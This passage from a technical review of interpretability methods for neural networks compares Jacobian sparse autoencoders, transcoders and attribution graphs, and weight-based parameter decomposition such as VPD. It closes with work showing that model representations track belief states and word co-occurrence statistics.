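loss = error in x + error in y + (λ/k²) Σ|Jᵢⱼ|

Here k is the number of active latents in each SAE, and Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which output latent i changes with input latent j. A change in input latent j reaches output latent i through the first SAE's decoder, the MLP and the second SAE's encoder. The last term penalises every link between input and output latents, much as an ordinary sparsity penalty penalises latent activity.

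With 32,000 latents on each side, J has about a billion entries for a single token. Only the entries for active latents need to be calculated, and with k = 32 there are at most 1,024 of these. Farnik and colleagues worked out a formula for J that needs only three matrix multiplications and a few simpler operations. Training the pair of SAEs took 72 minutes on a small model, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary SAE.

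In three Pythia models, the new SAEs had far fewer strong links than ordinary ones. At a well-chosen λ, they raised the loss only slightly more than ordinary SAEs did, and their latents were about as interpretable. Higher values of λ made reconstruction worse, almost entirely in the output SAE.

Farnik and colleagues also ran the method on networks with random weights. The links were much sparser in trained networks, and the penalty made a larger difference there. Interpretability scores had been nearly the same for trained and random networks, so the sparsity of links is better evidence of something the network learned. With ordinary SAEs, the links were also sparser in trained networks, but by less, which suggests that their latents match the network's computation only slightly better than chance.

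The method covers one MLP at a time. *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark for sparse links between SAEs, extends the formula to an MLP together with the residual stream that bypasses it. The Jacobian is then the sum of the contributions from the two routes. A pattern that the MLP doesn't use still passes through the residual stream, so its latent before the MLP can be strongly linked to its latent afterwards, even though the network has computed nothing from it.

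*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead preserves what newly fitted linear probes can decode from an activation. This keeps some information that minimizing squared error would lose. But the network's own weights stay fixed, so it may process the reconstruction differently from the original activation even if a new probe can still decode the same information.

### When a zero gradient is misleading

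These three methods choose directions using gradients at activations the network has produced. A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so it can be zero for a direction that matters a great deal.

Suppose a network outputs the smaller of a and 1, and a is currently 3. Small changes to a have no effect, so the gradient is zero, but ablating a changes the output from 1 to 0. The gradient is also zero when a neuron computes ReLU(a − 1) and a is 0, but raising a to 3 raises the neuron's activation from 0 to 2.

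Gradients of the loss also vanish when the network is right. At x = 0.2, the x² network outputs exactly 0.04, so the gradient of its squared error is zero, although the output still depends on w. Similarly, if a language model gives the correct token a probability of 0.999, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit is only −0.001. Even if one latent were responsible for that high probability, a gradient SAE would give it almost no extra weight on that token.

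We can instead compute a latent's importance from the second-order formula for KL divergence, as in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026). This doesn't require knowing the correct token, but the formula's entries are also close to zero when the model is confident, because p(1 − p) is about 0.001 when p is 0.999.

Integrated gradients can handle the first example. The method averages the gradient as a rises from 0 to its actual value, then multiplies the average by that value. Here a rises to 3, and the gradient is 1 until a reaches 1 and 0 after that, so the result is 3 × ⅓ = 1, which equals the effect of ablation. This takes more computation, and the result depends on the starting point. Bushnaq and colleagues used integrated gradients to measure links but not to choose directions.

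Farnik and colleagues lowered active input latents by 1, where a typical value was 2.5, and compared the resulting changes in the output latents with the Jacobian's predictions. The predictions nearly matched the measured changes for 97.7 percent of pairs of input and output latents. Local gradients therefore seem reliable for active latents on either side of one MLP. The test didn't cover inactive latents that could have become active. The approximation may also be worse over many layers, and Olmo and colleagues note that models may be insensitive to small changes around real activations but still respond to larger ones.

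A large gradient can also mislead. If a later layer reads a coordinate that is always zero in real text, the output has a gradient along that coordinate even though it carries no information. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) proves more generally that two functions can give the same output on every observed activation but have different gradients. The first step of the Local Interaction Basis guards against this problem by dropping directions along which activations don't vary, so both activations and gradients are needed.

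### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Another approach is to learn the layer's computation directly. A transcoder receives an MLP's input x and tries to predict its output, with the loss

loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ)

where ŷ is the prediction. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

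The main advantage of transcoders is that they make circuits easier to trace. An SAE latent affects later latents through the MLP's nonlinear neurons, so the strength of each link changes with the input. A transcoder replaces those neurons, so the direct links between its latents have fixed strengths. If an earlier latent has a value of 2, and its decoder direction has a dot product of 0.3 with a later latent's encoder direction, it directly contributes 0.6 to the later latent's input. Only the 2 changes with the text. Links through attention also depend on where the model attends.

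A related tool, the crosscoder, uses one set of latents to reconstruct the activations of several layers. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a crosscoder on an 18-layer model reached a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of latents. Sharing latents is useful because a feature often persists through many layers, and separate SAEs have to learn it again in each layer.

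Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic combined the two ideas in a cross-layer transcoder (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They then drew attribution graphs, which show how active latents lead from the words of one prompt to the model's next token. Researchers at several other organisations have since replicated and extended this work, as described on Neuronpedia.

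### How much is left to error terms

The hardest test is to replace every MLP with the transcoder's predictions and run the model. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 percent of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence, which leaves out the easiest cases. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent with 88 active latents per token, compared with 21.7 percent and 235 active latents for Haiku.

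For attribution graphs, Ameisen and colleagues modify this full replacement for each prompt. They copy the original model's attention patterns and normalisation, then add whatever the transcoder missed as an error term at every layer and token. The result matches the original model's activations exactly, but it would even with a bad transcoder. The errors appear in the graph as nodes with no inputs, so nobody can trace where they came from.

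Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on errors. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from latents or words in the prompt. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt without passing through an error. If each node in a three-step chain gets 80 percent of its input from the previous step and 20 percent from an error, completeness is 0.8 but replacement is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

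Ameisen and colleagues give examples for cross-layer transcoders and for ordinary ones trained on each layer.

| Measure | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length, one prompt | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness, another prompt | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement, same prompt as completeness | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The cross-layer transcoder's advantage in replacement may come mainly from shorter paths. A path of 2.3 steps at 0.80 per step would give a score of about 0.60, and a path of 3.7 steps at 0.78 per step would give about 0.40. These are close to the real scores, although the path lengths come from a different prompt.

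Using more active latents can also raise the replacement score. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) divides a fixed number of active latents among the layers according to need. It reached a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902 with 360 active latents per token. A JumpReLU transcoder had the worst reconstruction of the four designs tested but the second-highest replacement score, because it used 452 active latents, which gave the graph more routes that avoid errors.

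For some prompts, the graph attributes almost everything to error terms. When Haiku refused a disguised request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. Copying the attention patterns also leaves information out of the graph. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, but didn't show why the model chose it.

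By default, the graphs also leave out inactive latents, which can matter for the same reason as a zero gradient. Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. The model answers partly because these latents are inactive.

The graphs do predict some effects of interventions. Ameisen and colleagues ablated latents in the original model and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later latents and the influence shown in the graph. They also made the same changes in the original and the error-corrected model. The effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over further layers, and the size of the effects could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for a long chain.

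### Steps that a transcoder skips

Short paths make graphs easier to read, but the network may take more steps than they show. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows this with a hand-built network. The network has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 1 or −1, and has to compute whether a differs from b and c differs from d.

The first layer has two neurons for each pair of inputs. For a and b, one computes ReLU(a − b − 1) and the other computes ReLU(b − a − 1), so exactly one of them equals 1 if the inputs differ, and both are 0 if they match. Two more neurons do the same for c and d. The second layer adds all four values, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. If the inputs differ in both pairs, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. Otherwise the output is 0.

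A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer latents. Eight first-layer latents acted as a lookup table, and four of them detected the input combinations for which the answer is yes and wrote the final answer directly. The transcoder therefore represents the second layer's output as independent of the first layer's, but cutting the connection between the layers breaks the real network.

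The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the combined length of a latent's decoder vectors. A latent that writes one unit to each of two layers has a combined length of √2, about 1.41, while two latents that each write one unit to one layer have a total length of 2. The penalty is therefore lower when a latent computes the final answer early than when another latent activates later.

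The evidence from language models is less direct. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that in GPT2-small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active latents as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the top prediction came from the first two layers of a cross-layer transcoder, while with per-layer transcoders they were spread fairly evenly across layers. But the two kinds of transcoder for Gemma came from different projects, so other differences in training could explain some of this gap. Some shift towards early layers is also intended, since cross-layer transcoders are designed to represent a feature only once when several layers merely strengthen it.

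One reader argued that a skipped step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unusual inputs, and suggested testing the toy transcoder on numbers other than 1 and −1. This would be useful because the transcoder learned from only 16 inputs. But as one of the researchers replied, two methods of multiplication can always give the same answer and still work differently. Even if its predictions were right, a transcoder that skips a step would still mislead someone who wants to know whether the model works through intermediate steps.

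### A layer that only rotates a curve

Per-layer transcoders don't skip layers in this way, but they can still describe the data instead of the computation. This can happen in the earlier example of a layer that only rotates the curve y = sin x, say by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x).

A transcoder could describe this with one latent for x and another for y (plus two more for negative values). At the point (1, 0.84), those two latents have values of 1 and 0.84, which total 1.84. Alternatively, it could use a single latent for the stretch of the curve near that point. This latent would read the direction of (1, 0.84) and write the direction of (−0.84, 1), and it would need a value of only 1.31, the length of the vector (1, 0.84). The sparsity penalty therefore favours cutting the curve into segments, as it does in an SAE.

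*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* argues that transcoders approximate part of the network, so the features they extract don't depend on the input.

 

The rotation is a counterexample to that 2025 paper's claim. The layer applies the same rotation to every input, but the transcoder's latents depend on which points are in the data.

Crosscoders have the same weakness, since one latent can hold a segment of the curve before the rotation and the matching segment after it. The Apollo researchers' concession about ordinary transcoders therefore applies to ordinary crosscoders too. Jacobian SAEs also have this weakness, because their penalty on links also favours segments. If the latents on both sides represent segments, one active input latent affects one active output latent through a single link of strength 1, whereas if they represent x and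 y, there are two such links.

The Local Interaction Basis avoids the mistake because it can assign at most two directions to a plane, but that same restriction is probably why it failed on language models.

Real transcoders do seem to learn overly specific latents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Latents were also more specific in larger transcoders. The graphs can't show whether Haiku has several mechanisms for producing the word or the transcoder split one mechanism according to the contexts in its training text.

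In the rotation example, a researcher could settle the question by testing a point off the curve. The layer sends (1, −0.84) to (0.84, 1) as accurately as any other point, but a transcoder made of segments has no latent for it. They could also look at the layer's weights, which are just the four numbers of a rotation matrix.

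## Decomposing weights instead of activations

The rotating layer has the same four weights whatever curve its data lie on. Some researchers therefore decompose weights instead of activations, hoping to find only what the network itself does.

SAEs and transcoders replace part of a network with a different kind of function, usually a much wider one. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that such a replacement can compute things the original layer couldn't, so its internal structure may be quite different from the layer's. It is also hard to translate what a latent does into an edit to the network's weights. If researchers instead split the weights into parts that add up to the original, any selection of those parts adds up to a set of weights for the same architecture.

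### From attributions to random ablations

Apollo Research introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025). The method splits a network's weights into components, each with as many parameters as the whole network. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then adds up the k components with the highest estimates and trains this partial network to match the original's output.

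Another penalty keeps the components simple by lowering the rank of their matrices, the number of independent directions a matrix can write to. The aim is the shortest possible description of the parts of the network that each input uses. The method found the known mechanisms in several toy networks, including one that stored features in superposition and one that spread a computation over several layers.

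The method was impractical for anything much larger. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey point out in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) that every component takes up as much memory as the whole network. The researcher also has to choose k in advance, and the method works only for a narrow range of settings. Gradient-based estimates of the effect of removing something can also be badly wrong, as in the earlier example of a network that outputs the smaller of a and 1.

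Stochastic parameter decomposition replaces the full-sized components with small pieces of individual weight matrices, and the gradient estimates with a learned prediction of which pieces the network can do without. It tests these predictions by removing random amounts of those pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the mechanisms in all the toy networks they tried, including two on which the older method had failed. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended this approach to small transformers. The paper also describes an alternative method that looks for directions in weight space by reconstructing the gradients for individual inputs instead of the weights.

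In April 2026, many of the same researchers published adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the first of these methods to decompose a full language model. Its main addition is an adversary that searches for the most damaging removals.

### How VPD works

VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one pieces plus a leftover:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

A piece reads how far the input x points along v and writes that amount of u, so its output is (v · x)u. The rotation that turns (a, b) into (−b, a) needs two pieces, one that reads a and writes it to the second coordinate, and one that reads b and writes −b to the first. Goodfire, the company that led the work on VPD, argues that decomposing weights also gives a way to decompose activations, because each piece has a direction for reading and one for writing. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which leaves room for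 superposition.

VPD trains a second network to predict each piece's causal importance, g, at each token. A value of 1 means that the original network needs the piece there, and 0 means that removing some or all of the piece should not change the output. The second network is a transformer that takes the original network's activations at every layer and token as input. Its predictions for a token can also depend on later tokens, which makes sense because what a piece does at one token may affect only later predictions.

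To test the predicted values, VPD multiplies each piece by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the piece stays. If g is 0, the mask equals r, so it can take any value from 0 to 1. If g is 0.4 and r is 0.5, the mask is 0.7. The leftover Δ always has an importance of 0, so the network must work without it.

VPD then runs the network with the masked weights and measures the KL divergence between its predictions and the original network's. It draws r at random for some masks, while for others an adversary adjusts r by gradient ascent to maximize the divergence. The full loss has five terms.

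| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | KL divergence under random masks | 0.5 |
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence under the adversary's masks | 0.5 |
| Importance | High importance values | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Pieces that are important at many tokens | 0.0001 |
| Leftover | The mean squared entry of Δ | 10,000,000 |

The last weight is so large because the entries of Δ are tiny. By the end of training, their mean square was about 0.0000024.

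The importance term sums gᵖ over all pieces and tokens. The power p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the sum closer to a count of the pieces in use. The frequency term multiplies each piece's total, s, by log₂(1 + s), so a piece that is important twice as often adds slightly more than twice as much to the term.

Suppose one piece does two unrelated jobs, each at 100 tokens in a batch and never at the same token. The importance term is 200 whether VPD keeps this piece or splits it into two, one for each job. If the frequency term has half the weight of the importance term, the two terms add up to 965 for one piece and 866 for two, so training favours the split.

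### Why every combination must be removable

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that piece A adds 3 to a token's logit and piece B subtracts 3. A method that only removed all the unneeded pieces together could give both an importance of 0 and leave both out of its explanation of the prediction. But if someone later removed A alone, perhaps to delete another behaviour, the logit would fall by 3. VPD also tries masks that keep one piece and remove the other, so the output stays the same under every mask it tries only if both pieces have an importance of 1.

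This requirement lets researchers combine explanations. If one prompt needs pieces 1 and 2 and another needs pieces 2 and 3, a network that contains all three should handle both prompts, because the piece that each prompt doesn't need does no harm.

Random masks are a weak test of the requirement. With 100 cancelling pairs like A and B, random masks would typically shift the logit by about 12, because most errors offset one another, while the worst masks would shift it by 300. When the researchers trained without the adversary, they could find masks under which the network did worse than random guessing.

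The choice of masks also changes what a circuit seems to contain. The language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket after "< u , v". Removing the pieces that write layer 1's attention output at the last token cuts this to 0.015, so the model needs them. The researchers then did the same in a circuit they had found for this prediction. The probability stayed near 1 when each mask was set to the piece's importance value, but fell to 0.021 under adversarial masks, much closer to the real model's 0.015.

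The same requirement should stop VPD from cutting the rotated curve into segments. At the point (1, 0.84), a piece that reads that point's direction and writes the rotated direction correctly outputs (−0.84, 1). But a mask can also leave on the piece for the segment near x = 2. That piece reads a similar direction, so it adds to the output, which becomes (−1.36, 2.15). A decomposition into segments therefore fails, although it would pass if VPD always switched the other segments off.

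An unrestricted adversary would also reject good decompositions. Suppose 1,000 unused circuits in superposition each raise or lower a logit by 0.01. Their combined effect is typically about 0.3, but an adversary that removed only those that lower the logit would raise it by about 5. VPD's evaluation therefore makes the adversary use the same values of r for every passage in a batch, so it has to find flaws that affect many passages.

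### Results on a small language model

The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, leaving out the embedding and output matrices. They started with 38,912 pieces across the other 24 matrices, and about 10,000 were still in use after training. On average, 205 pieces had an importance above 0 at each token, or about 2 percent of those in use.

The next table compares versions of the model without the leftover Δ. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

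| Version of the model | Next-token loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

An increase of 0.23 with about 205 pieces per token is a fairly good result, since it covers every layer at once. But with only those pieces, the model predicts text no better than the original did an eighth of the way through training.

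The decomposition is much less robust to the adversary. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. Giving all 50,277 tokens equal probability would produce a KL divergence of at most 10.8, so removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces does more damage than replacing the model's predictions with equal probabilities. The researchers think they can improve on this, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. They suggest deciding that by considering which removals people would realistically make.

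VPD can also decompose attention, whereas attribution graphs usually copy the original model's attention patterns. In layer 1, one head mostly attends to the previous token, and several others do so to some extent. The researchers traced this behaviour to one piece of the query matrix and one of the key matrix, both of which span several heads. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces had little effect. A method that treated each head as a unit would have to describe the same behaviour several times.

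### Comparison with transcoders

The researchers also trained transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLPs with them at once. VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did for a given number of active parts, however the researchers counted them. This comparison favoured VPD, because VPD trains on the model's output, while ordinary transcoders train on each layer's activations. VPD also trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for the transcoders.

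When the researchers trained the transcoders on the output as well, VPD's clear lead disappeared. With 16 active latents per layer, transcoders trained and tested on the original model's activations raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But transcoders trained this way raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5 when each one's input included the errors of those before it. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every test.

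The transcoders seem to have learned to work together under one set of conditions rather than learning what each MLP does. VPD's stability is therefore stronger evidence in its favour than its original lead. The random masks used in its training probably contribute to this stability by exposing the pieces to many kinds of disturbance.

To compare interpretability, the researchers gave a language model several passages on which a piece was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. VPD's pieces scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents and better than transcoder latents trained on the output, but only after the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

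### Feature splitting

VPD seems to resist feature splitting. The researchers trained it with half, twice and four times the original number of pieces, and each time about 6,500 to 7,000 remained in use (counted slightly differently from the figure above). By contrast, the number of transcoder latents in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

They also checked how often a piece of a small decomposition had more than one match in a larger one, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 between writing directions as a match. For ordinary transcoders, 57 percent of the latents in a 4,000-entry dictionary had more than one match in a 32,000-entry dictionary. The equivalent figure for VPD was 2.7 percent.

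This second result is weaker than it looks. When the researchers trained VPD from different random seeds, the average similarity between a piece's writing direction and its best match was only 0.48, so many pieces may have no match in another decomposition, let alone two. The steady number of pieces in use doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that VPD avoids splitting.

### Editing the model by hand

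If the pieces correspond to real parts of the model's computation, changing one should have a predictable effect. The researchers found a piece in layer 2 that was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. They replaced its writing direction with the output direction for the letter "o", which made the model complete emoticons as surprised faces.

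They compared this with low-rank adapters trained to make the same change. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit but other text more. One trained on 947 examples disturbed both less. The researchers chose the task because the model had a few pieces devoted to emoticons, so the result shows that such an edit can work, but not how often it would.

In a later experiment on the same model, one of the researchers tried to remove its ability to predict German by training a single number, the strength of one piece that responded to German. Four German tokens were enough to reduce the model to chance on German with little damage to English, while adapters needed 32. The training was designed to preserve only English, yet French and Spanish were almost unharmed. Italian got worse, and the piece turned out to respond to Italian too.

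The researcher acknowledged that the comparison isn't quite fair, because VPD had already used a lot of German text to learn the pieces. Nobody has tested whether an SAE latent would have worked as well. But the training objective didn't penalise damage to French or Spanish, so the model's keeping both is some evidence that the piece corresponds to a real division in its weights.

### Grounding weights in activation features

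In *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026), Cao, Pruinelli and Thai argue that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions and that activations can help to choose between them. They train an SAE and a set of rank-one weight components together, pairing each latent with one component. A component is on when its latent is active and off otherwise. The loss combines the SAE's error in rebuilding the activations with the components' error in rebuilding the matrix's output.

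Unlike VPD, this method gets its training signal from the matrix's own output, so it doesn't have to pass gradients back through all the later layers. It also drops VPD's requirements that the components sum to the original weights and that every combination of unneeded components be removable.

Cao and colleagues used three tests to compare their method with VPD and a transcoder on one MLP matrix in the first layer of GPT2-small. The first was a version of the odd-one-out test. In the second, a language model judged whether a component responded to the same kind of text as the SAE latent it affected most. The third removed the components with the strongest effects on a chosen SAE latent and measured how far the change was confined to that latent.

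| Method | Odd one out | Match in meaning | Precision of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 0.68 | 1.02 | 3.1 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.94 | 3.0 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.9 |
| Chance | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |

These tests partly favour methods that work from activations, because two of the three use SAE latents as the standard, although that SAE was trained separately. Ignoring importance values below 0.1 also raised VPD's score on the first test to 0.53, about the same as the transcoder's. Without a separate SAE loss, the transcoder did nearly as well as the new method on the other two tests, so pairing with latents may not be the main reason for the gains.

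Cao and colleagues then decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT2-small into 442,368 components and used them to study the attention heads that complete the earlier sentence about Mary and John. They identified parts of those heads, such as one that responds to repeated names, and traced how the parts feed into one another. One head helps stop the model from repeating "John". Removing just one query component and one key component from that head's weights largely suppressed the attention pattern it uses to do this.

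The decomposition wasn't always fine enough, though. In another head, it found a component for any token that follows a name, but the computation depends on which name came before.

Basing the components on an SAE may also bring back splitting, the problem that decomposing weights was supposed to solve. In the rotation example, the SAE could learn a latent for each stretch of the curve, and the component paired with each latent could read that latent's direction and write the rotated one. Both errors in the loss would be small, but nothing would test what happens when the other components are on. Cao and colleagues accept that VPD's ablation loss is designed to prevent splitting, but adding it to their transcoder made the results worse.

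### Whether weights escape the data

VPD also depends partly on the data. The pieces and the leftover must add up to the network's weights, but the text used in training affects how VPD divides those weights.

If every input to the rotating layer lies on the line y = x, one piece is enough. It reads the average of x and y and writes it along (−1, 1), so it turns (2, 2) into (−2, 2), as the layer does. The rest of the matrix gives zero on every point of the line, so VPD can mark it as unneeded. If the inputs fill the plane, VPD needs two pieces. The decomposition therefore depends on which inputs the researchers use, even though the layer's four weights are the same in both cases.

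The frequency penalty also depends on the data. In the earlier example, one piece did two jobs at 100 tokens each, and splitting it reduced the penalty. If the jobs coincide at more than about 18 of those tokens, a single piece has the lower penalty, because two pieces would both count as important wherever the jobs overlap. The decomposition could therefore merge or separate the same two jobs depending on the mixture of text, even if the network stayed the same.

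VPD still uses the data differently from an SAE. Its loss has no term for reconstructing activations, so capturing a pattern in them doesn't in itself lower the loss, and splitting the pattern into segments fails when the masks turn on other segments. VPD is therefore less likely than an SAE to describe structure that the network doesn't use, but it can still miss mechanisms that the network never uses on the training text. A piece with an importance of 0 on all of that text may still matter on other inputs.

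The researchers see some advantage in this dependence. They suggest decomposing a model on a narrow set of inputs, which might take much less compute and would find only the pieces relevant to one kind of behaviour.

### Scale and simplicity

VPD decomposed a model that is tiny by current standards, and the decomposition took a lot of compute. Judging by its published dimensions, the network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

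VPD may also work less well on larger models. Cao and colleagues applied it to one matrix each in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. VPD's pieces scored 0.20 and 0.22 on the odd-one-out test, where chance is 0.20, while their own method scored 0.62 and 0.57. They set VPD's importance penalty to the same strength on all three models, although VPD's developers describe that setting as one of the most sensitive. Better tuning might help, but adjusting the penalty automatically during training did not help.

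It is also unclear what makes a piece simple. VPD's developers first relied on rank, but found that some rank-one pieces did two unrelated jobs, one when the input pointed along the reading direction and another when it pointed the opposite way. They added the frequency penalty to separate these jobs. They chose the penalty's form largely by trial and error, and say they have no principled measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

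One reader worried that methods like this favour parts that matter on only a few tokens, while the circuits most worth understanding might be active much more often. VPD can keep parts that are nearly always in use. For example, the two parts responsible for attention to the previous token are important at over 96 percent of tokens. But the frequency penalty discourages such parts, and the researchers haven't measured how many it breaks up.

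Even an ideal list of pieces would leave much of the computation unexplained. VPD looks for a short description of the weights in use, but the network's nonlinear steps also determine how the pieces combine. The researchers' graphs show how strongly one piece influences another, but nobody could calculate the model's output from a graph alone.

### Whether there are true mechanisms to find

People who talk of finding a network's mechanisms imply that there is one correct list of them. Researchers can test this, as they did for SAEs, by training from different random seeds and comparing the results. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports the average cosine similarity between each piece or latent and its nearest counterpart from another seed.

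| Method | Average similarity between seeds |
|---|---|
| VPD, writing directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, reading directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole pieces | 0.28 |
| Transcoder trained on activations | 0.81 |
| Transcoder trained on the output | 0.44 |

VPD's pieces are much more consistent than they were before training, when the similarity for whole pieces was about 0.01, but far less consistent than the latents of ordinary transcoders. The training target may partly explain this gap, since plain end-to-end SAEs and transcoders trained on the output were also inconsistent.

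Low agreement is a concern for a method meant to find the network's own parts, even though high agreement wouldn't prove that the pieces are right. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and they prefer a faithful decomposition to a reproducible one. If they are right, a piece with a clear label may be a real part of one valid description of the network and have no counterpart in another.

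## When features of the data are the ones wanted

Methods that use outputs, gradients or weights are meant to leave out patterns that the network doesn't use. Leaving them out matters less if a well-trained network uses most of the patterns in its activations, and it may not matter at all to someone who wants to study the data.

### Why a good predictor tracks its data

Training rewards a network for using patterns that help prediction, which is the main reason to expect features of the activations and features of the model to overlap. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) made this idea precise with hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token with each move. Someone who sees only the tokens can work out how probable each hidden state is. This list of probabilities is called the belief state.

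One such source endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next. One who sees "10" knows that the next digit is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability. Both should therefore give 0 and 1 a probability of one half. But if the next digit is a 0, the first observer knows that another 0 will follow, and the second knows that a 1 will. A network that treated "01" and "10" the same because they lead to the same prediction for the next digit would predict the digit after that less accurately.

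A recurrent network, which carries a single state from token to token, has been proved to need all such distinctions to make the best possible predictions. The proof doesn't directly cover transformers, which can look back at earlier tokens through attention, so Shai and colleagues tested small ones. In the first test, the source had three hidden states, and its possible belief states formed a fractal inside a triangle. A linear map from the network's 64-dimensional activations recovered the same fractal.

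The second source emitted two random bits and then their exclusive or. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network therefore represented distinctions that don't affect the next-token prediction. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers.

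A network doesn't need to represent belief states linearly to predict well, since someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the same task without doing so. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether their networks used the belief states.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues ran such a test on six open language models in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026). They prompted each model with 20,000 tokens from hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed for the study. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers then replaced the belief states at the last ten tokens with different ones. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the model's predictions moved towards those that the new belief state implied. Inserting random belief states did not have this effect. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026)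 describes a similar result for transformers that represent the belief states of several interacting agents.

This is good evidence that the models use part of the belief state, but it may be only the part that determines the next token. Balcells and colleagues also changed belief states in ways that left the next-token prediction the same. These changes showed up in later layers, but the researchers couldn't establish whether they affected predictions of tokens further ahead. They also trained simple readouts on each layer's activations. In most cases these predicted the data better than the model's own output did, so the activations contained useful information that the models didn't fully use.

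### Shapes that come from word counts

Other researchers have derived the shapes found in activations directly from statistics of text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often two words appear near each other. If words i and j have probabilities Pᵢ and Pⱼ and appear together with probability Pᵢⱼ, their association is

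Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

An entry of the matrix M is zero when the two words appear together as often as expected by chance. Simple word embedding models, which learn one vector per word, build those vectors from the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues.

Suppose each season's name has an association of 1 with itself, 0 with the neighbouring seasons and −0.6 with the opposite one. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the matrix has two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalue, 1.6:

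(1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1)

Each word takes one coordinate from each eigenvector, so spring is at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). The seasons form a circle, although the method does not specify one. The same happens whenever words lie on a cycle and their association depends only on the distance between them, falling smoothly as that distance grows. Karkada and colleagues found that the months in Wikipedia approximately meet this condition, and that both word embeddings and language models arrange the months in a circle.

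The circle survived in word embeddings even when the researchers removed all the statistics on how often months appear together, because the use of many other words also depends on the season. "Ski", for example, appears more often near "December" than near "August".

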